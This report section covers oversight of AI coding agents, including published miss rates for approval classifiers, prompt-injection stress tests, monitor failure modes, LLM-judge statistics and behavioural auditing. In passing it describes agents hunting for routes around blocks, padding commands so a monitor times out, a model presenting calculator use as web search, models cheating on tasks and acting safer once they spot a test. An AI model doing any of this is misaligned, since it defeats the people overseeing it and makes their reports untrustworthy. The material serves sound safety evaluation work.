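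When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another approach. In most sessions, the reason is just the name of the rule. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, Anthropic originally ended the run at this limit, but according to its current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action. This saves useful work but also lets a persistent agent keep looking for a way around the block.

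### The published error rates

The figures below are the developers' own.

| System and test | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, real requests that users had approved | Not published | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review, synthetic cases of overstepping | Not published | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% missed |
| Auto-review, hard set of MonitoringBench | Not published | 3.9% missed |
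| Auto mode, real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Auto mode, real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

These results do not show which system is better, because the tests differ. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers three types of attack, and it rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that were not serious enough to deny. On MonitoringBench, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any one of its actions, which is easier than rejecting every harmful one. The 0.9% may overstate false alarms, since users sometimes approve dangerous requests that a reviewer is right to deny.

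The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary accidents, but it is based on 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. Anthropic measured the miss rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rate may differ.

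Auto mode makes far more errors on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions of the kind that go to the classifier. By those figures, about 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, so a better classifier could not have caught them.

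In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic, running each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than the approval systems. With permission checks off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped over two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated auto-review, which could change the results.

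### When an approval is out of date

A correct approval can still lead to a harmful action, for example if the harness runs something other than what the reviewer approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026) points out that even a perfect classifier does not prevent this unless the harness compares the final action with the approval before running it.

The other reason is that circumstances can change between the decision and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 16 database operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In one, the agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation, but another program changes the record before the agent can promote the snapshot to official use. Promoting it is unsafe if it has now failed validation, but still fine if the other program only updated an audit field. A commit guard is a check that runs at the moment the agent makes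 its change and is meant to distinguish these cases.

The table gives results from 3,520 scripted trials per method. In 1,600 of them, the other program's change was harmless.

| Check | Unsafe changes, all trials | Blocked when the other change was harmless | Tasks safely completed, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
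| Block if anything tracked has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the relevant record has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Block if a safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The condition check did best because it tested whether the change mattered, but someone has to write down every relevant condition. The two stricter guards are easier to set up, but they block so much harmless work that operators may switch them off.

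Checking the conditions first and writing separately was useless here because the researchers timed every change to fall between the two steps. When changes arrived at random times, this method allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap was very short. The gap is much longer when a person takes 30 minutes to approve an action, so the harness should check the conditions again when the approved action runs, within the same database operation that makes the change.

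The guard also needs a trustworthy record of what the agent read. In a further test with proposals from three small language models, one guard relied on the version number that the model wrote in its proposal. The models sometimes wrote the wrong number, and this guard allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of cases. A guard that used the harness's record of the version allowed none.

### Blocking unsafe steps and finishing the task

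After a monitor blocks an action, the agent still has a task to complete. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) used τ-bench, where customer service agents must follow written procedures. A verifier checked each proposed tool call against the rules before it ran. It blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks correctly and without violations. Dantas and colleagues review this finding, which has not yet been replicated. The checks also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

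The study divides successful tasks into safe and unsafe successes:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

An agent that refunds the right customer without first confirming their identity has achieved an unsafe success. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, 10 safely and 30 unsafely. If blocking turns all 30 unsafe successes into failures, it prevents the violations, but the agent still completes only 10 tasks safely. A company that counts only blocked actions would conclude that the safeguard works well, even though the agent now fails 90 of the 100 tasks.

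OpenAI's experience with Codex is more encouraging. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial the agent finds an acceptable solution more than half of the time. Coding agents often have several ways to reach the same result, whereas a customer service procedure may allow only one. But this figure measures recovery from single denials, not how many whole tasks ended safely.

How the harness explains a block affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on blocked actions that were no longer safe to repeat. When told only that the record had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy, the models retried the action 48.2% of the time. Showing them the current record reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a safety condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. Some unsafe retries remained even in the best case,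 so the guard has to stay in place after the explanation.

Mistaken blocks add up over long runs. At the 0.4% false positive rate published for Claude Code's auto mode, a run of 300 harmless tool calls has about a 70% chance of at least one mistaken block, if errors are independent. If each block ended the run, long runs would be impractical. Claude Code lets the agent continue, so after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to retry once.

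### Human reviewers and alert fatigue

People who get many approval requests stop reading them, so asking a person to respond to an alarm is less safe than it seems. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans.

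To test how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Their detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells auto mode. Still, the fall in detection during a session is hard to explain without fatigue. People rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both auto mode and a hurried human reviewer would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

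Evidence from real use is weaker. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model found severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the safeguard. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall from its code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow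 or noisy checks.

Companies can reduce the load by settling routine cases in advance. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

Alarms can also arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, which delays review. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm and can handle 12 an hour, but 20 arrive each hour. After eight hours, 64 alarms are waiting, and the newest will wait more than five hours if the reviewer takes them in order. An agent acting every 10 seconds would complete about 1,900 actions in that time. The reviewer could take the most dangerous alarms first, but the backlog would still grow by eight an hour until the company hired more reviewers or reduced the number of alarms.

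### When the monitor fails

A monitor may crash, time out or return an answer the harness cannot read. The harness can then fail closed, which stops the action, or fail open, which lets it proceed.

Claude Code mostly fails closed. Anthropic can run the classifier on its own servers, and if the server returns no verdict on an action, the harness denies the action. After ten such responses in a row, the harness can end the agent's turn. The exception is when the classifier is unavailable to review a second agent's finished work. The first agent still receives the work, with a note to verify it. Withholding the work would not undo what the second agent had already done, but passing it on lets the first agent act on any bad information it contains.

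Codex tells the agent whether its action was denied or the review timed out, and explains that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. This is useful because the agent should respond to a denial with a safer plan, but after a timeout it may only need to request the same review again.

Failing closed causes little disruption when failures are rare and scattered. If the reviewer handles 720 of every 10,000 actions and is unavailable for 0.1% of those requests, failing closed stops fewer than one extra action per 10,000. But failures tend to cluster, and an hour's outage could halt every agent in a company. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, for instance if it has moved half of a database and the application needs all of it.

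Failing open, or letting actions proceed when the monitor fails, keeps the work going but gives attackers a reason to break the monitor. If an overlong command makes the monitor time out, an attacker can pad a harmful command until it passes unchecked. A reasonable compromise is to let reversible actions continue during an outage and hold the rest. Operators would also need a prepared way to finish or reverse operations that would be dangerous to leave half done.

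## How is an agent tested continuously after release?

Drift can make an agent less safe after release. Alarms about individual runs may not reveal this, because they don't show how often the agent fails overall or how its next version will behave. Companies therefore keep testing released agents on fixed tasks and on samples of real work.

A testing pipeline for the calendar agent might work like this:

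1. Engineers keep a versioned test set of, say, 200 tasks, including ordinary bug fixes, packages with hidden instructions, and files the agent must not touch.
2. Before each update, they run every task several times in a sandbox with copied files and fake access keys.
3. They compare the results with a release threshold that they set in advance.
4. If the update meets the threshold, they give it to a small share of users.
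5. An LLM judge scores a sample of live traces.
6. Software sends a drift alert if the scores get worse.
7. Engineers turn confirmed failures into tests for the next version of the test set.

A test's version has to cover the tasks, the starting files, the harness, the tools and the grader (whatever scores the results). Otherwise a score can change when the agent has not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes two tests that seemed to show a model's behaviour becoming harder to judge from its chain of thought. OpenAI read the disputed cases and found that much of the decline appeared to come from mismatches between the monitor and the graders. It decided to leave both tests out of future reports until it had fixed them.

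### Why one pass is weak evidence

The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, a Qwen model's score fell from 0.80 in its first run to 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model's rose from 0.10 to 0.70. A tester who ran each model only once could have ranked either one ahead.

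Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, running each combination of model and harness ten times. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. It still varied at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's word choice as predictable as possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that many reported improvements are only 2 to 3 points, which is within this range.

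Two measures describe repeated runs. If each run passes independently with probability p, then over k runs

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  (at least one run passes)

pass^k = pᵏ  (every run passes)

An agent that resists a hidden instruction 95% of the time has a pass@20 (at least one success in 20 attempts) of almost 100% and a pass^20 (success in all 20) of 36%. Pass@k is reasonable for tasks where a user can try again and keep the best answer, but pass^k is usually the relevant measure for safety, because obeying one hidden instruction can leak the keys.

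Passing a test once is only weak evidence that an agent is reliable. By the method used earlier for quiet monitors, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 95% after one pass, 14% after 20 passes in a row and 1% after about 300. These limits apply only to the repeated task, so the company also needs to test the agent on a variety of tasks.

### Comparing two versions

To compare an old version with a new one, engineers can run both on the same tasks from the same starting state. For task i, let dᵢ be the share of unsafe runs with the new version minus the share with the old version. If d̄ is the average of these differences over n tasks and s is their standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the change is roughly

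d̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n

Suppose each version attempts 200 tasks ten times, the new version is unsafe 2 percentage points more often on average, and s is 12 points. The interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the new version is probably worse. If the engineers had instead given each version a different set of 200 tasks, and unsafe rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval would run from −2.9 to 6.9 points and they could not tell which version was safer. Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

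The n in the formula is the 200 tasks rather than the 2,000 runs, because ten runs of one task do not count as ten independent tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses a bootstrap instead of a formula. For this example, software would draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing the same task to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the average difference. It would do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results would form the interval.

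Engineers should also look at results on individual tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one of them. Nobody had repeated the runs, so they couldn't tell whether the lead on that task was stable.

A release threshold should use the unfavourable end of the interval. A rule such as "release unless the new version is significantly worse" rewards small tests, because a company that runs only ten tasks will rarely find a significant difference. Requiring the upper end of the interval to be below, say, 1 point instead prevents a company from releasing with too little evidence. For the most serious failures, such as uploading keys, one confirmed case might be enough to stop the release.

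### Limited rollout

After the sandbox tests, the company can randomly assign 1% of real runs to the new version and leave the rest on the old one. Randomizing makes the comparison fair, and because both versions run at the same time, a change in users' work affects both. If the agent keeps memories or edits files that later runs depend on, the company should assign whole projects rather than single runs.

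If the agents complete 100,000 runs a day, a 1% rollout covers 1,000, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will probably not appear on the first day. A limited rollout is useful mainly because it reduces harm while the company gathers evidence. Starting with low-risk projects reduces harm further, but the results then provide little evidence about high-risk ones.

### Scoring live traces

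Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a system for scoring agents in use. About every ten minutes, the software selects stored traces and sends them to an evaluation service, which scores them for qualities such as safety. The scores then go to logs and dashboards. The operator can filter traces by properties such as duration, choose what percentage to score, and cap the number scored in each cycle to control costs.

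Because the scoring is asynchronous, it is better for measuring trends than for stopping harm. It needs the prompts, responses, system instructions and tool definitions, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default. If these are missing, the dashboard may show no results. Google Cloud advises operators who see no results to check their records first.

A cap on the number of sampled traces can distort the average score. Suppose the operator samples 10% of traces, up to 100 per cycle. A quiet cycle with 500 runs contributes 50 traces, while a busy one with 5,000 contributes 100, only 2% of its runs. If the agent fails more often at busy times, a simple average of the scores will understate its failure rate.

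### Which traces to sample

In uniform sampling, every run has the same chance of selection, so the share of unsafe runs in the sample directly estimates the overall rate. But reviewers see few of the riskiest runs. If 2,000 of 100,000 runs involve payments or access keys, a uniform sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them.

Risk-weighted sampling selects dangerous kinds of work more often. Suppose the company scores 500 high-risk runs and 500 low-risk runs:

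| | All runs | Runs sampled | Unsafe runs found | Runs each sampled run represents | Estimated unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 500 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Low risk | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 | 196 |

The unsafe share of the sample is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many risky runs. Weighting each run by the number it represents gives 276 unsafe runs in 100,000, or about 0.28%. In general,

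overall rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

where N is the number of all runs, yᵢ is 1 if sampled run i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and πᵢ is the chance that run i had of entering the sample.

In this example, the single unsafe low-risk run accounts for 196 of the 276. If reviewers had found no such runs, the estimate would have been 0.08%, and if they had found two, 0.47%. A uniform sample of the same size would give a slightly more precise overall rate but a much poorer estimate for the high-risk runs. Weighting also cannot correct for the absence of runs that had no chance of selection. If a filter excludes every run shorter than a minute, the failure rate of those runs stays unknown.

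### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far these estimates assume that the scores are right, but an LLM judge misses some unsafe runs and flags some safe ones. Specificity is the share of safe runs that the judge correctly passes, or one minus the false positive rate. The judge's flags come from both kinds of run:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

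true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% recall and 97% specificity flags 5% of runs, the estimated share of unsafe runs is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. At that rate, 260 of 10,000 runs would be unsafe. The judge would flag 208 of those and about 292 of the 9,740 safe runs, for a total of 500. More than half of its flags would be wrong, but the company could still estimate the overall rate.

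Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this correction from work on imperfect diagnostic tests. They estimate the judge's recall and specificity from a calibration set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the sample of scored cases.

That uncertainty can be large. If the company scored 10,000 traces but calibrated the judge on only 100 unsafe and 100 safe runs, the interval around 2.6% would span 0% to about 6%. With 2,000 safe runs and the same 100 unsafe ones, it would narrow to about 1.5% to 3.7%. Extra safe runs help most because nearly all the traffic is safe, so a small error in specificity shifts the estimate far more than a small error in recall. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few cases of each kind first, then using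 the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

The correction fails in several situations:

- **The judge is no better than chance.** If recall and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. If they add up to slightly more, small errors in either figure produce huge errors in the estimate.
- **Harm is very rare.** If one run in 10,000 is unsafe, this judge flags 3.008% of runs, compared with 3% if none are. No realistic calibration set could reliably measure that difference. The formula can even give a negative rate when the judge happens to flag fewer runs than expected.
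- **Live runs differ from the calibration set.** If specificity is 96% on live traffic instead of 97%, the same 5% flagged rate implies a true rate of 1.3%, half the original estimate.
- **The judge's errors depend on the model.** A company might calibrate a judge on the old agent and reuse the figures for the new one, whose behaviour may be easier or harder to judge.

Fiedler tested the last problem on two small models' answers to exam questions. Recall + specificity − 1, often called J, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models could rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The test used exam answers rather than agent runs, but there is no reason to expect judges to be more consistent on long traces.

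An alternative correction takes the rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flagged rate in all the traffic and in that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better than the other correction when the judge was weak. However, it needs labelled runs from each version of the agent, and Lee and colleagues show that this kind of method can be biased if the mix of labelled runs differs from the mix of live runs.

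### How often judges agree with people

Researchers check judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, but raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a formal check of whether agents' tool results supported their answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the formal check 20.9%, so they would have agreed about 75.4% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

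κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.09.

Judges agree well with people when the criteria are specific. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge matched human verdicts on task success in 97 of 100 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.94. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested three judges on 126 trajectories of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and kappa ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. The judges rarely disagreed with people about whether the agent had completed the task, but disagreed more often about the evidence behind its answer.

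Agreement tends to fall when a judge has to follow a long sequence of events. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with three annotators on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges did well at spotting improper file reads, damage to the environment and excessive use of resources. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking its actions across a long log. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used 117 traces and six criteria. It found average agreement of 0.73 on the development traces and 0.67 on the test traces, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa.

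Scoring each step separately doesn't necessarily improve a judge's agreement with annotators. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another study of phone agents, a judge that read whole trajectories had a kappa of at least 0.64 with each annotator. A judge that scored each step separately was more lenient and had kappas of only 0.51 to 0.61. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that whether a step makes progress can depend on hundreds of earlier steps, which a check of the final state ignores.

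Human labels are not perfect either. Before discussing their differences, the annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, so a judge that matches human labels 90% of the time may be about as consistent with them as another person would be. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has a good design for comparing a judge with people. Three experts labelled 100 trajectories using exactly the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts.

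Most of this evidence is about task success, on test sets where both success and failure are common. It doesn't provide the specificity (the share of safe runs correctly judged safe) that a company needs to adjust a low measured rate of harm for false alarms. For example, three false alarms in 100 safe runs are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 8.5%.

### Drift alerts

A drift alert compares recent scores with a baseline. Suppose a judge normally flags 2% of 1,000 sampled traces each week. The weekly figure varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. An alert set two standard errors above the baseline would go off at 2.9%. A company that tracked 20 independent measures this way would have roughly a 50% chance of at least one false alert each week. Setting the alert at three standard errors, or 3.3%, cuts that to about 5%, but a real rise from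 2% to 3% would then have only about a 25% chance of triggering it in any given week. Combining several weeks of data makes it easier to detect small, lasting changes.

An alert does not identify the cause. Google Cloud defines quality drift as a fall in performance caused by changes in users' behaviour or outside data, but a higher flagged rate can also come from the model, the tools or the judge. The company can narrow this down with three checks:

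- Have the judge rescore a fixed set of old traces. If the scores differ, the judge has changed.
- Rerun the fixed test set. If the results are worse, the model or harness has probably changed.
- Compare runs of the same type. If each type has the same rate as before, users are probably giving the agent more of the risky types.

Red Hat, a software company, points out that an agent can pass its fixed test set and still fail because a tool has changed the format of its responses. The tests may miss the change because the sandbox contains a copy of the old tool.

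Some evidence suggests that misbehaviour rates vary a lot even when the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of ChatGPT traffic by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found that the typical variation in misbehaviour within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the system instructions during these periods, so the variation may not have come only from users.

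### Turning a failure into a test

When a monitor or a user reports a real failure, engineers can turn it into a permanent test, as OpenAI did with failures of a long-running model. For the calendar package that stole access keys, the engineers save the project as it was before the installation, replace the real keys with fake ones, and store a harmless copy of the package that tries to send the fake keys to a server they control. The grader checks whether the keys reached the server, rather than whether the agent said it had been careful.

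Next, they run the old version of the agent repeatedly to confirm that the test reproduces the failure. If the old version leaks the keys in 3 of 20 runs, one clean run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the failure rate were still 15%, even 20 clean runs in a row would happen about 4% of the time.

A good test also has a harmless version, such as one with a normal date library, so that an agent cannot pass by refusing to install anything. The engineers can vary the package's name, the hidden code and the user's request, and withhold some variants from the people who write the fix. Otherwise the fix may work only for the original incident.

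Tests made from past failures do not measure the overall failure rate. OpenAI's system card includes a benchmark built around real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a test set can also make a new version look better than it is. If engineers choose tasks because the old version happened to fail them once, any version, including the old one, is likely to do better on the next run. Engineers should therefore rerun the old version on the new tests instead of counting its original failures.

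### Replaying conversations with a new model

Tests made from known failures leave out situations that have not yet gone wrong. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, try to cover more of these by replaying recent conversations using an unreleased model. They remove identifying information, select user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, which they add to their list. They then choose a fixed grader for each kind and estimate how often it will occur. After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

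OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four model releases, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the main forecasts before looking at the real results, but after changing the method once the model was already public. Where rates later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, and OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

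In the GPT-5.4 test, simply assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same did nearly as well as replay. Replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was not more accurate on average. It did better in the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, where it was more accurate in 8. A forecast is most useful in such categories, but a company does not know in advance which ones they will be.

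OpenAI used replay to check for regressions before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The system card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs before other safeguards. Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public conversations. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

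OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct the estimates for this oversampling, as in risk-weighted sampling of traces.

### How a replay differs from the original

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

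To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the replay environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from the live service's, and they have since corrected this.

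The problem is harder for agents because their tools depend on files and services that change. If engineers replay the calendar fix a month later, the package may have a new version and the shared code may have changed. They also can't let an untested model act on the live systems, since it could cause the harm they are testing for.

OpenAI's solution was to have another language model imitate the tools. For about 120,000 coding runs by its own employees, the researchers gave that model the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a classifier based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated run, and asked which was real. The classifier mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without this extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, which is close to guessing.

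That is a good result, but it comes from one company's internal coding work, and a stronger classifier might still notice differences. The imitation also becomes less reliable as the new model's behavior diverges from the original trajectory. For example, if the old agent never opened the key file, its trace doesn't record what would have happened next.

### Petri and Bloom

Replay covers ordinary use, but automated behavioural auditing creates situations that may be rare in real traffic. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. An auditor starts from a short written scenario and simulates the user and the tools, a target model responds, and a judge scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

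Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 scenarios, including ones about agents colluding with each other and agents receiving sensitive private information. For each model tested, two auditors ran every scenario once, and three judges scored the results. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly provoke each behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

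Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures a behaviour that researchers have already chosen. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might provoke it, acts out the scenarios with the target, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Each run can produce different scenarios, so researchers need to publish the configuration file along with the result.

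To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with uninstructed models. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often as the instructed one. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

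The result still depends on the models that run the test. In one experiment, a trait raised scores by about 6 points when Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. A company that changes the testing model between releases could mistake a weaker test for a safer agent. The elicitation rate also does not predict how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because Bloom writes its scenarios to provoke it.

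### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. This awareness can make an agent look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of cases in real traffic, compared with 26.8% in tests designed to provoke scheming.

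Anthropic tried to make Petri more realistic by rewriting scenarios and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in signs that the target had recognised a test. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that the new scenarios had made less obvious. A lower score after such a change therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is safer.

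Another approach is to give the auditor real system instructions, tool definitions and code, as Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The judge mistook the audit for real use in 4.6% of pairs without these materials and 32.8% with them, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks at about the same rate either way, so recognizing the audit may have made little difference for that model on those tasks.

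Petri's newest version includes an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside a real harness such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, Dish still intercepts most tool calls and has the auditor supply the results. The target could therefore detect an impossible file listing or an inconsistent error message even though the harness is real.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests. The model recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves safely in all 800, but it behaves unsafely in 10 of the other 200. The overall unsafe rate is 1%, but the rate in the unrecognised tests is 5%. Reporting both rates is helpful, though the recognised tests may also differ in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

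Some situations look like tests no matter how realistic the details are. In Kissane and colleagues' scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, combining a more realistic script with real materials fooled the judge in only 19.3% of pairs. The judge was also more likely to mistake a genuine transcript for a test if it involved a harmful request than if it showed routine coding.

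## How do safeguards change as threats change?

A safeguard can become less effective even if its code does not change, because attackers look for methods its developers did not anticipate. Developers respond by updating their rules, classifiers and sometimes the agent's model while the system is in use. An update's benefit depends on how soon it reaches users and how many attacks it then stops.

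### One update from start to finish

Suppose a monitor finds that the calendar agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a package's documentation and uploaded a file of access keys. After revoking the keys, the company can block that package within minutes. The block is unlikely to disturb other work, but it doesn't protect against other packages with similar instructions, so the engineers also start working on a broader defence.

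The team first saves the case, as it would for a permanent test, and checks whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction. If the agent's upload was a backup the programmer asked for, adding it to the training data as an attack would teach a classifier to block backups.

A single example is usually too little to train a classifier on, so a language model generates variants with different wording and targets. It also generates harmless counterparts, such as documentation that explains how to upload a crash report. Without these, the classifier might learn to flag any text that mentions an upload.

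The engineers then decide whether to change a rule or retrain a classifier. Changing a rule is enough if the attacks share an action that legitimate work never needs, such as sending a key file to an unlisted address. If the attacks differ from harmless text only in their meaning, the engineers need to retrain the classifier, which takes longer and has less predictable effects.

Before releasing a new version of a safeguard, developers test it on attack variants kept out of training, on older attacks, and on ordinary work. Even a small rise in the false positive rate matters because nearly all traffic is harmless.

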